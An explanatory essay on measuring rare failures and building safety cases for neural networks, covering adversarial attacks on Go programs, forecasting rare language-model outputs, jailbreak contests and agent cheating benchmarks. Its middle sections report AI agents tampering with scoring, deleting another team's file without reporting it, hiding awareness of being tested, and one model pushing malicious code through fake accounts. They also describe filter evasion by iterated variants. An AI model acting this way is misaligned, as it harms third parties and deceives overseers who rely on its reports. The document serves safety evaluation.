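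The defences did increase the computation needed for a successful attack. After nine rounds of training, a new opponent could still win 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the defended program's computation, but further training barely improved its results at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by the computation needed to train a winning opponent. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo fully robust.

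### Two sources of chance in a language model

A language model's input is a prompt or, for an agent that uses software tools, a task scenario. Its output is usually random because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and the software draws one token at a time from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time.

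*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability p(x) as the probability that an answer to prompt x shows a given behaviour. The failure rate over many prompts is the average of p(x), and very different models can have the same average.

Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 answers on average. In the first, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure. In the second, one prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do. A test that samples one answer per prompt can't distinguish these models. But a user who submits the same ordinary prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the first model fail and almost no chance of seeing the second fail. Someone who knows the bad prompt can make the second model fail every time.

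One can get a violation fraction in the earlier sense by choosing a threshold τ and counting a prompt as violating if p(x) is above τ. The first model then has no violating prompts for any τ above 1 in 10,000, while the second has a violation fraction of 1 in 10,000 even with τ at 99%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive billions. Jones and colleagues use the prompts that came closest to causing a failure to forecast the worst one in a much larger set:

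1. Draw m prompts at random and measure p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The printed formula has the wrong sign before b.)
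5. Convert this score back to a probability. It is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern. The logarithm of the worst probability then shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

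For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for two more tenfold steps gives 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a p(x) of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. For a billion prompts, the forecast is about 9%. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the threshold for the top 0.1% were 10⁻⁵·⁵, about three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be six times as high.

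Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that another model had written to ask for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

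The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. So the method is usually informative but occasionally fails badly, and it is impossible to tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the failures.

They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast is most useful. Jones and colleagues note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

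These forecasts all assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that users do not adapt their prompts to the model's answers. The experiments also extended to at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, far fewer than the billions a deployed model receives. The line describes only prompts in the same tail. If a model had a hidden trigger, ordinary prompts would probably not contain any part of it, so the ten highest scores would not help predict its effects.

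### Probabilities too small to sample

The method needs p(x) for each prompt, but *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The probability of one exact answer can be calculated without sampling, by running the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 30% each has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues rely on this calculation. But a model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so the probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour.

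Importance sampling can cover many wordings at once. It draws answers from an altered model that shows the behaviour often, and corrects for the alteration:

Pr(behaviour) = average of [ 1 if the answer shows the behaviour, else 0 ] × P(answer) / Q(answer),

where P is the answer's probability under the original model and Q its probability under the altered one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers show the behaviour, and each of the 400 is 10⁻⁸ times as likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.4 × 10⁻⁸, or 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the altered model practically never uses some of the wordings that the original could produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

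A behavior can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of multi-level splitting to estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely output, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

The same paper proposes a family of rules for grading such estimates, because ordinary error measures favor the wrong ones. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of zero is off by 10⁻⁵ and an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is off by twice as much, although the second is far more useful. The proposed rules are "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the best expected grade by reporting the true probability.

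*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines both steps. It estimates the risk of each sampled prompt efficiently and uses extreme value theory to find the share G(τ) of prompts whose risk is above τ. Replacing F with G(τ) in the formula for repeated uses gives the chance that at least one of n independent prompts has a risk above τ.

### Prompts chosen to cause failures

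People who want a model to misbehave choose their prompts for that purpose. In March and April 2025, members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models working as agents to break their rules, in a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, and the testing company Gray Swan. About 62,000 attempts, or one in 29, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

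The 3.4% rate depends on the contestants as much as on the models. It would have been higher if the contestants had been more skilled, or if any of them had simply repeated an attack that worked. When an opponent can repeat a working attack, as with KataGo, the rate matters less than whether such an attack exists and how much effort it takes to find.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports the chance that an attack on a model's safeguards succeeds within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 76% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If only a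 few kinds of attack ever work, repeating the others achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than a hundred attempts.

### What a cheating rate supports

The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary, non-adversarial tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

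The published rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 8.0%.

These figures support a comparison on the 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average of 62.8% means that it cheated in at least 16 of them, since no scenario can contribute more than 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of its runs. A few runs cannot account for a gap that wide. The gap between 0.8% and 8.0% is less reliable, because two scenarios in which Gemini 4 Neon always cheated could produce it, and a different choice of scenarios might have left both out.

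The figures don't show how often a model would cheat on other work, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to reveal hazards and did not sample tasks at random. Users may see more or less cheating than the tracker reports, depending on how many chances to cheat their tasks offer. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all tasks, a model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11% of task types, with 95% confidence, and more runs of the same scenarios would not lower that limit.

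*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. This is plausible, but the rates are not evidence for it. Such evidence would require measuring the same models in both settings.

Such measurements are needed because a company's newer models do not improve on every kind of test. In September 2026, UK AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This does not contradict GPT-6.2 Astra's first place in Gray Swan's ranking, since GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version.

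A measured rate also depends on how well the evaluators detect failures. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI used a language model to monitor for cheating, and it describes the measured rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches four fifths of the cheating and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%. UK AISI also warns that harm can grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

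### Models that recognise a test

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. Suppose it does so in a share r of runs, misbehaves at rate f₁ in those runs and at rate f₂ in the others. The measured rate is

F = r f₁ + (1 − r) f₂.

The value of r is different in use. Suppose f₁ is 0.1%, f₂ is 5%, and the model recognises 90% of test runs as tests. Then F is 0.59%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, the failure rate in use is 4.8%, eight times as high. This is another case of the change of distribution described in the previous section. Inputs that don't look like tests are 9.5 times as common in use, so K is 9.5 and the upper limit on the rate in use, K·F, is 5.6%.

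Evaluators can't easily measure r, because a model may not write down what it has recognised. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used tools to examine the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts, this activity showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it in its written reasoning. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, these signs were most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

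A security incident in July 2026 shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can also accompany bad behaviour. UK AISI gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, an exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The model wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

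Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 10% to 36%. That range applies to this exercise under these permissive conditions, and we can infer little from it about ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

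With about four additions, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear for only three models.

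So a failure rate measured with questions may not hold when the same model is carrying out a task. The replays also make it doubtful that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the setting was simulated, since evidence that it was real changed the model's answers but not its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model finds a justification for the approach it is already taking.

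Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The measured rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because a lower f₂ and a higher r both reduce F. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, whose written reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

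They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that the setting is simulated, partly because some models write the same thing during real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises every test could have a measured failure rate of zero and still have any failure rate in ordinary use.

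## When can a violation fraction support a safety argument?

A small violation fraction can form part of a safety case when evaluators know how closely their test resembles real use and no opponent is choosing the inputs. Evaluators of a language model often lack that knowledge, and an opponent in Go steers the game into positions that the program never trained on, but many networks face neither problem. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulation requires one for nuclear energy, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

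### The argument and its premises

The argument multiplies four numbers:

expected number of accidents ≤ N · K · F · h.

The chance of at least one accident in N uses is at most N × K × F × h, regardless of how the uses depend on one another. Here F is an upper bound on the violation fraction in tests, K is the largest factor by which any input can be more common in use than in the tests, and h is an upper bound on the probability that a violation leads to an accident. With a million uses, K = 2, F = 10⁻⁶ and h = 1%, the chance of at least one accident is at most 2%.

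The calculation has five premises:

1. Every output of the network that can cause harm violates the property.
2. The tests cover the inputs in use, so K has a known limit.
3. Nobody selects inputs because they make the network fail.
4. The number of uses and the harm from a violation have known limits.
5. F holds with a stated confidence that is high enough for the decision.

A false premise can make the result very inaccurate. If an attacker can supply a violating input every time, the failure probability per use rises from K·F to 1, and the limit in the example rises from 0.02 accidents to 10,000. If the property permits some harmful outputs, the formula omits the accidents they cause.

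### Why a fraction above zero can be acceptable

The basic argument for relying on a violation fraction, which Webb and colleagues made for the self-driving car, is that most applications tolerate some risk and large networks are too hard to verify. Verifiers have become much faster since then, but they still do not scale to the largest networks, which can have billions of weights, according to *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025). Mangal and colleagues add that a worst-case requirement treats all nearby inputs alike, although some may hardly ever occur.

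Safety regulation already tolerates some risk. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the British principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Even under the strict limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft systems, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They also note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

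### From a violation to harm

A network that labels every image "dog" never changes its label under noise, so its violation fraction is zero for the property "the label stays the same". Dong and colleagues use this example to show that a reliability claim needs a property about the correct label.

Even that property can omit some causes of harm. Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and other equipment. They used HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team considers what would happen if each flow of data in a system were wrong, late or missing. A wrong label could bring the robot too close to the equipment. A correct label that arrives too late could presumably do the same, and a test on single images would not reveal the delay. Their reliability estimate covers only the labels, and they leave detection timing, localisation and tracking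 to future work.

A fault tree then connects component failures to accidents. Suppose the robot comes too close only if the network mislabels a pipeline and a separate acoustic guidance system also fails. If the network fails this way on one mission in 1,000, the guidance system fails on one in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in 100,000. If the same conditions disturb both systems, both could fail on as many as one mission in 1,000.

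The kind of error also matters. A network that reads a red traffic light as green can cause a crash, while the opposite error mostly causes a delay. An engineer who has only a bound on total errors must assume that all of them are the dangerous kind. A safety case also has to connect a component's failure rate with how often a hazard arises and how severe it is, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes. Without a limit on severity, even a very small F does not limit the expected harm.

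### The operational profile

Reliability engineers describe a system's expected inputs with an operational profile, a numerical account of how people will use the system. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to construct a profile and use it to guide testing.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the profile matters with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%. Another tester, with the numbers reversed, measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly photographed pets is 90.7%. Either tester can obtain this figure by weighting the results:

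error rate = 0.571 × 5% + 0.429 × 15% = 9.3%.

Wiesbrock's proposed method does this for much more complicated settings, such as automatic trains. An engineer models the weather, track, signals and other features together with their probabilities, and draws test cases from the model.

Weighting corrects for a changed mix of cats and dogs, but not for a new camera that makes dogs harder to recognise. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore gives a component a separate probabilistic guarantee for each operating situation, which applies only while the assumptions about that situation hold. The failure probabilities remain usable if fog becomes more common, but there is no failure probability for a situation that nobody listed.

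Two pictures of the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels, so listing situations is not enough for images. Dong and colleagues compress each of the robot's images from 196,608 numbers to eight, and use the compressed data to estimate how common each kind of image is. They then estimate the share of misclassified inputs in a small region around each sampled image, and average these shares, giving more weight to common kinds of image. The result estimates F under the operational profile. This assumes that the collected images represent future use and that all inputs within a small region are equally likely. It also treats the estimates for different regions as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Violations can also depend on fine detail that the compression removes, even if eight numbers are enough to describe the objects in a scene.

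If no one can justify a limit on K, the measured F still describes the test inputs and may help to compare networks, but it doesn't give a failure rate in use. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. This yields useful information about the network, but the safety argument still lacks a failure rate in use.

### When someone or something selects for failure

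Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. This distinction is sensible if the engineer can show that no attacker is present, but someone can also cause a safety failure deliberately. Sutton and colleagues warn that a classifier can perform excellently in tests and still have weaknesses that "cannot be efficiently detected at random". On German traffic signs, as on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on most test images (77%), while random changes up to five times as large affected only 5.1% of the vulnerable images.

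Evidence that nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures has to come from outside the network. An engineer can show who can influence the inputs, whether any of those people would gain from a failure, and whether they can see the result and try again. On all three points, the evidence is strong for a camera inside a locked machine and weak for a public upload form. If someone is choosing inputs to cause failures, the safety argument needs a worst-case proof, evidence that violations are hard to find, or a limit on the damage a successful attacker can do.

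A system can select violating inputs even without an attacker. Suppose a planning program generates 1,000 random routes for a robot and takes the one that a network rates safest. If the network wrongly gives a top rating to one random route in 1,000, and these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the routes wrongly gets a top rating. The program then tends to choose that route. The network's violation fraction on random routes is 0.1%, but its failure rate on chosen routes could be hundreds of times higher.

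*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) considers a similar problem in electricity grids, where a learned controller moves the grid into a more stressed state than any in the historical data. A risk score that previously corresponded to a low probability of violation then corresponds to a higher one, so a threshold based on the old data lets through too many violations.

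### How low a rate can testing establish?

N draws without a violation only limit the failure rate to about 3/N, so it takes a long time to demonstrate a very low rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out what this kind of limit means for aircraft, using a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. To meet this target, a program that receives ten inputs per second can fail on at most one input in 3.6 × 10¹⁴. The table gives the average test time before the first failure of a program that exactly meets the target, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

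| Inputs in use | Average test time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about three times as long, with no failures during that time. Running 10,000 copies of the ten-per-second system at once shortens the average from 1.14 million years to 114 years. Testing can therefore support strict targets for systems that rarely have to act, such as some emergency shutdown systems, but not for flight control.

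For small neural networks, the time to run the program is no longer the obstacle if software can check the property automatically. Webb and colleagues' six-input car-collision network processed 10 billion draws in about three minutes. At that speed, the 10¹⁵ draws needed for Butler and Finelli's strictest case would take a little over seven months.

The obstacle is now how well simulated inputs match real ones. If one real input in a million comes from a situation that the simulation leaves out, failures there could exceed the bound by a factor of several hundred million. Random draws also test only the network, not the sensors, the timing or the rest of the aircraft.

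Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a test. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge, and a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours is only one half. For a 99% chance, the failure-free test has to be 99 times as long as the period of use.

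Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first few bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Retraining a network makes such extrapolation even less trustworthy, because changing the weights to fix one violation can create others elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini warn of the same risk in ordinary software, where a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount.

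A good record with similar products adds limited support to a safety argument. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the observer again starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next product is still about 8%, even if that product really is similar. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining such a record with a long failure-free test increases confidence only modestly.

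A stated confidence level also accounts for only some of the doubts. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) considers a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. Because the sample is large, the method initially assigns an uncertainty weight of only 0.0008, then adds more for doubts about data quality. (The weight is not a margin of error. An ordinary 95% interval for the share of missed cones runs from about 3.6% to 5.2%.) The added amount is a judgement, and more pictures from the same doubtful source would not reduce it.

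### What current guidance asks for

Regulators ask for evidence on several of these premises. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects proof that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. It lists robustness testing, representative data, performance monitoring, control over system changes and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A violation fraction could be part of the robustness testing. The declared domain and the data requirements concern the operational profile, and the safety assessment connects the network's errors with harm.

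EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. In response to the EU's AI Act, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. The work builds on earlier guidance for what the agency calls Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

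The international standard ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Many errors made by trained networks are of this kind. Road data also complicate the statistics. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* points out that the data can cluster by route and weather, that failures may be correlated, and that software updates change the system during the observation period. A million kilometres on the same few roads is therefore weaker evidence than a million kilometres drawn at random from all the roads where the vehicle will drive.

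An engineer can comply with a standard without calculating a failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to explicitly require failure rates, because calculating them is not practical for every system. Where it is practical, an engineer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### What a worst-case certificate leaves out

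A worst-case proof holds under any distribution, but it covers only one region and one property. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's label for each of 10,000 test digits stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost every new handwritten digit will differ from all 10,000 by much more than that in many pixels, so none of the proofs applies to it. Mangal and colleagues raise this objection to proofs around chosen inputs, and add that the inputs are usually chosen ad hoc.

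Certified accuracy uses one fixed distance for every image. Bosman and colleagues instead estimate, for each image, the largest distance at which a verifier can prove that the label stays correct. They test several distances at once, use the results to narrow the range, and repeat. The estimates form the network's robustness distribution.

For 11 of 12 ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits, the distances from images to their nearest violations were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. Two networks with log-normal distributions can have the same fraction of images without a violation within a given distance, yet have different median distances. For example, suppose 90% of images have no violation within 0.01 for both networks. The median distance could still be 0.015 for the first and 0.036 for the second, if the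 second has a much wider spread.

| Largest change per pixel | First network: images with no violation | Second network: images with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.98% | 97.6% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 72% |

The first network is better against very small changes and the second is far better against larger ones, but they look equal when compared only at 0.01.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, which suggests that the distances give some information about new digits from the same source. But this is a statistical conclusion about a random image, so it again depends on the operational profile. It is weakest for the least robust images, because a test of the overall shape can easily miss a difference among the few smallest distances. For most of the networks trained on attacked images, the distances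 did not fit the log-normal pattern. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took so much computation that it limited the precision of the distributions.

A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer, as it would for the network that always outputs "dog". Satisfying one of the standard properties for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks does not rule out a collision. Littlewood and Strigini explain that, for all software, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. For example, a proof about small changes in pixel values does not cover the effects of a cracked lens.

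Adversarial training can reduce accuracy enough to make a system less reliable overall. Dong and colleagues tested a ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision on ordinary images, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They conclude that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

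### A factory camera and a content filter

For example, a neural network might inspect camera images of five million metal parts a year to reject cracked ones. About one part in 1,000 has a crack, so the network would inspect about 5,000 cracked parts a year. The property requires it to reject every one.

To measure F, the engineers need cracked parts found some other way, such as by X-ray. Parts that the camera rejected would be a biased sample because they leave out the cracks it misses. Suppose an X-ray check of randomly chosen parts finds 3,000 cracked ones, and the camera rejects them all. Then, with 95% confidence, the camera misses at most 0.1% of cracked parts, or five a year on average. If a later pressure test catches nine tenths of those, at most one cracked part every two years reaches a customer, on average. This assumes that the pressure test works as well on cracks the camera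 misses as on other cracks. If the camera and the pressure test both miss the finest cracks, up to five cracked parts a year could reach customers.

Adding simulated sensor noise to the pictures is useful but does not replace photographing more parts. With 300 cracked parts and 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, the engineers would have three million images. If the network rejected them all, that would show noise is not a problem for those 300 parts. But the sample would still contain only 300 cracks, and the bound for new parts would be 1%, ten times higher than with 3,000 parts photographed once.

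The fixed lighting and constant product make the operational profile fairly easy to defend, but it can still change. If 1% of cracked parts start to come from a new supplier whose metal has a different finish, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, or 55 missed parts a year. Nobody is trying to fool the camera, but engineers who adjust the production machines to minimise rejected parts may accidentally find settings that make cracks harder to see. A regular X-ray check of some accepted parts would detect both problems.

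Now suppose a network that must block banned images on a website also catches all of 3,000 banned images drawn at random from past uploads. As with the cracked parts, F is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, but here the conclusion about future use does not follow.

A user whose image the filter blocks can crop it, change its colours and try again, learning from each result. Once one variant works, others can copy it. The share of banned uploads that pass could then rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% within a day, even though the network has not changed. A new sample taken after the attack would show the higher rate, but that estimate would be accurate only until users found the next variant.

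The site's operators need other evidence. They can pay skilled testers to get past the filter and record how long it takes. They can also limit how many banned images someone can publish after getting past it. Suppose moderators block a working variant within six hours, and each account can upload five images an hour. A group with 100 accounts could then publish at most 3,000 banned images with that variant, regardless of F. Whether this limit is acceptable depends on the content, since 3,000 advertisements are a nuisance but even one image of child abuse is a serious harm.

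The violation fraction is still useful for checking whether the same filter blocks harmless images. People who upload holiday photographs do not search for versions that the filter will wrongly reject, so a random sample of their uploads can support a claim about how often the filter blocks these photographs by mistake, as long as the sample is kept up to date.

### Combining proofs, samples and guards

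An engineer does not have to choose one method for the whole input region. If a verifier can prove the property in one part of the region, and a guard keeps the network from acting in the parts with known violations, only the remainder needs a statistical bound:

F ≤ u · f,

where u is the probability that an input falls in the remainder and f is an upper bound on the violation fraction there.

Suppose a proof covers 98% of inputs, a guard covers 0.5%, and the other 1.5% are undecided. If 3,000 random draws from the undecided part contain no violation, the violating fraction f of that part is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the violating fraction for the whole system is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Without the proof and the guard, the same bound would require 200,000 draws with no violation. The proof also makes the argument less sensitive to changes in use, because the proved part stays free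 of violations under any input distribution. If undecided inputs become ten times as common but the mix among them stays the same, the bound rises tenfold.

Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2019 but had not yet finished implementing it. It first calculates a set of flat-sided regions that must contain every violation of their property, so the property is proved to hold everywhere else. The regions are larger than necessary, so the algorithm samples inside them to estimate what share of their probability comes from violations. This works best for networks with few inputs. For an image classifier, the regions may cover nearly the whole input space, and the method is then no better than plain sampling.

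The electricity-grid method combines exact checks with sampling while the system is running. Grid operators want to know whether the failure of any single component would overload another. A full calculation for every possible failure takes too long, so they use a faster model to select the cases that need one. They then run the full calculation on a random sample of the skipped cases in the grid's current state. If 300 checks find no overload, at most about 1% of the skipped cases would cause one, with 95% confidence. Because the sample comes from current conditions, the operators don't need to know how current conditions differ from past ones.

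Other systems can monitor the inputs for changes. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a detector for such changes to a model of how failures lead to accidents, so that the estimated risk rises when conditions move away from the training data. Such a detector suits gradual changes such as worsening weather, but it is a poor defence against one carefully altered image, because a single image hardly affects the overall distribution.

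If a network has five inputs and its known violations lie in a list of boxes, software guarding against them only has to compare each input with the limits of each box. Nobody can write such a list for photographs. One alternative is to run two different networks and hand over control when they disagree, but their errors may coincide. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all images are hard, and each of two networks fails on 10% of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each then fails on 1% of images. If their failures on hard images are independent, both fail on 0.1% of images, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all images. Bosman and colleagues similarly found that images that were easy to attack in one neural network were generally easy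 to attack in others. But the attacks they found differed between networks and often led to different wrong labels, so comparing two networks could still catch some of them.

The guard also needs a safe fallback. If 0.5% of inputs trigger it and the network runs once a second, the guard will take over about 18 times an hour. A factory robot that can stop safely can do so each time, though it will work more slowly. Because an aircraft cannot stop in flight, it needs a second controller with its own safety case covering the situations in which the first one fails.
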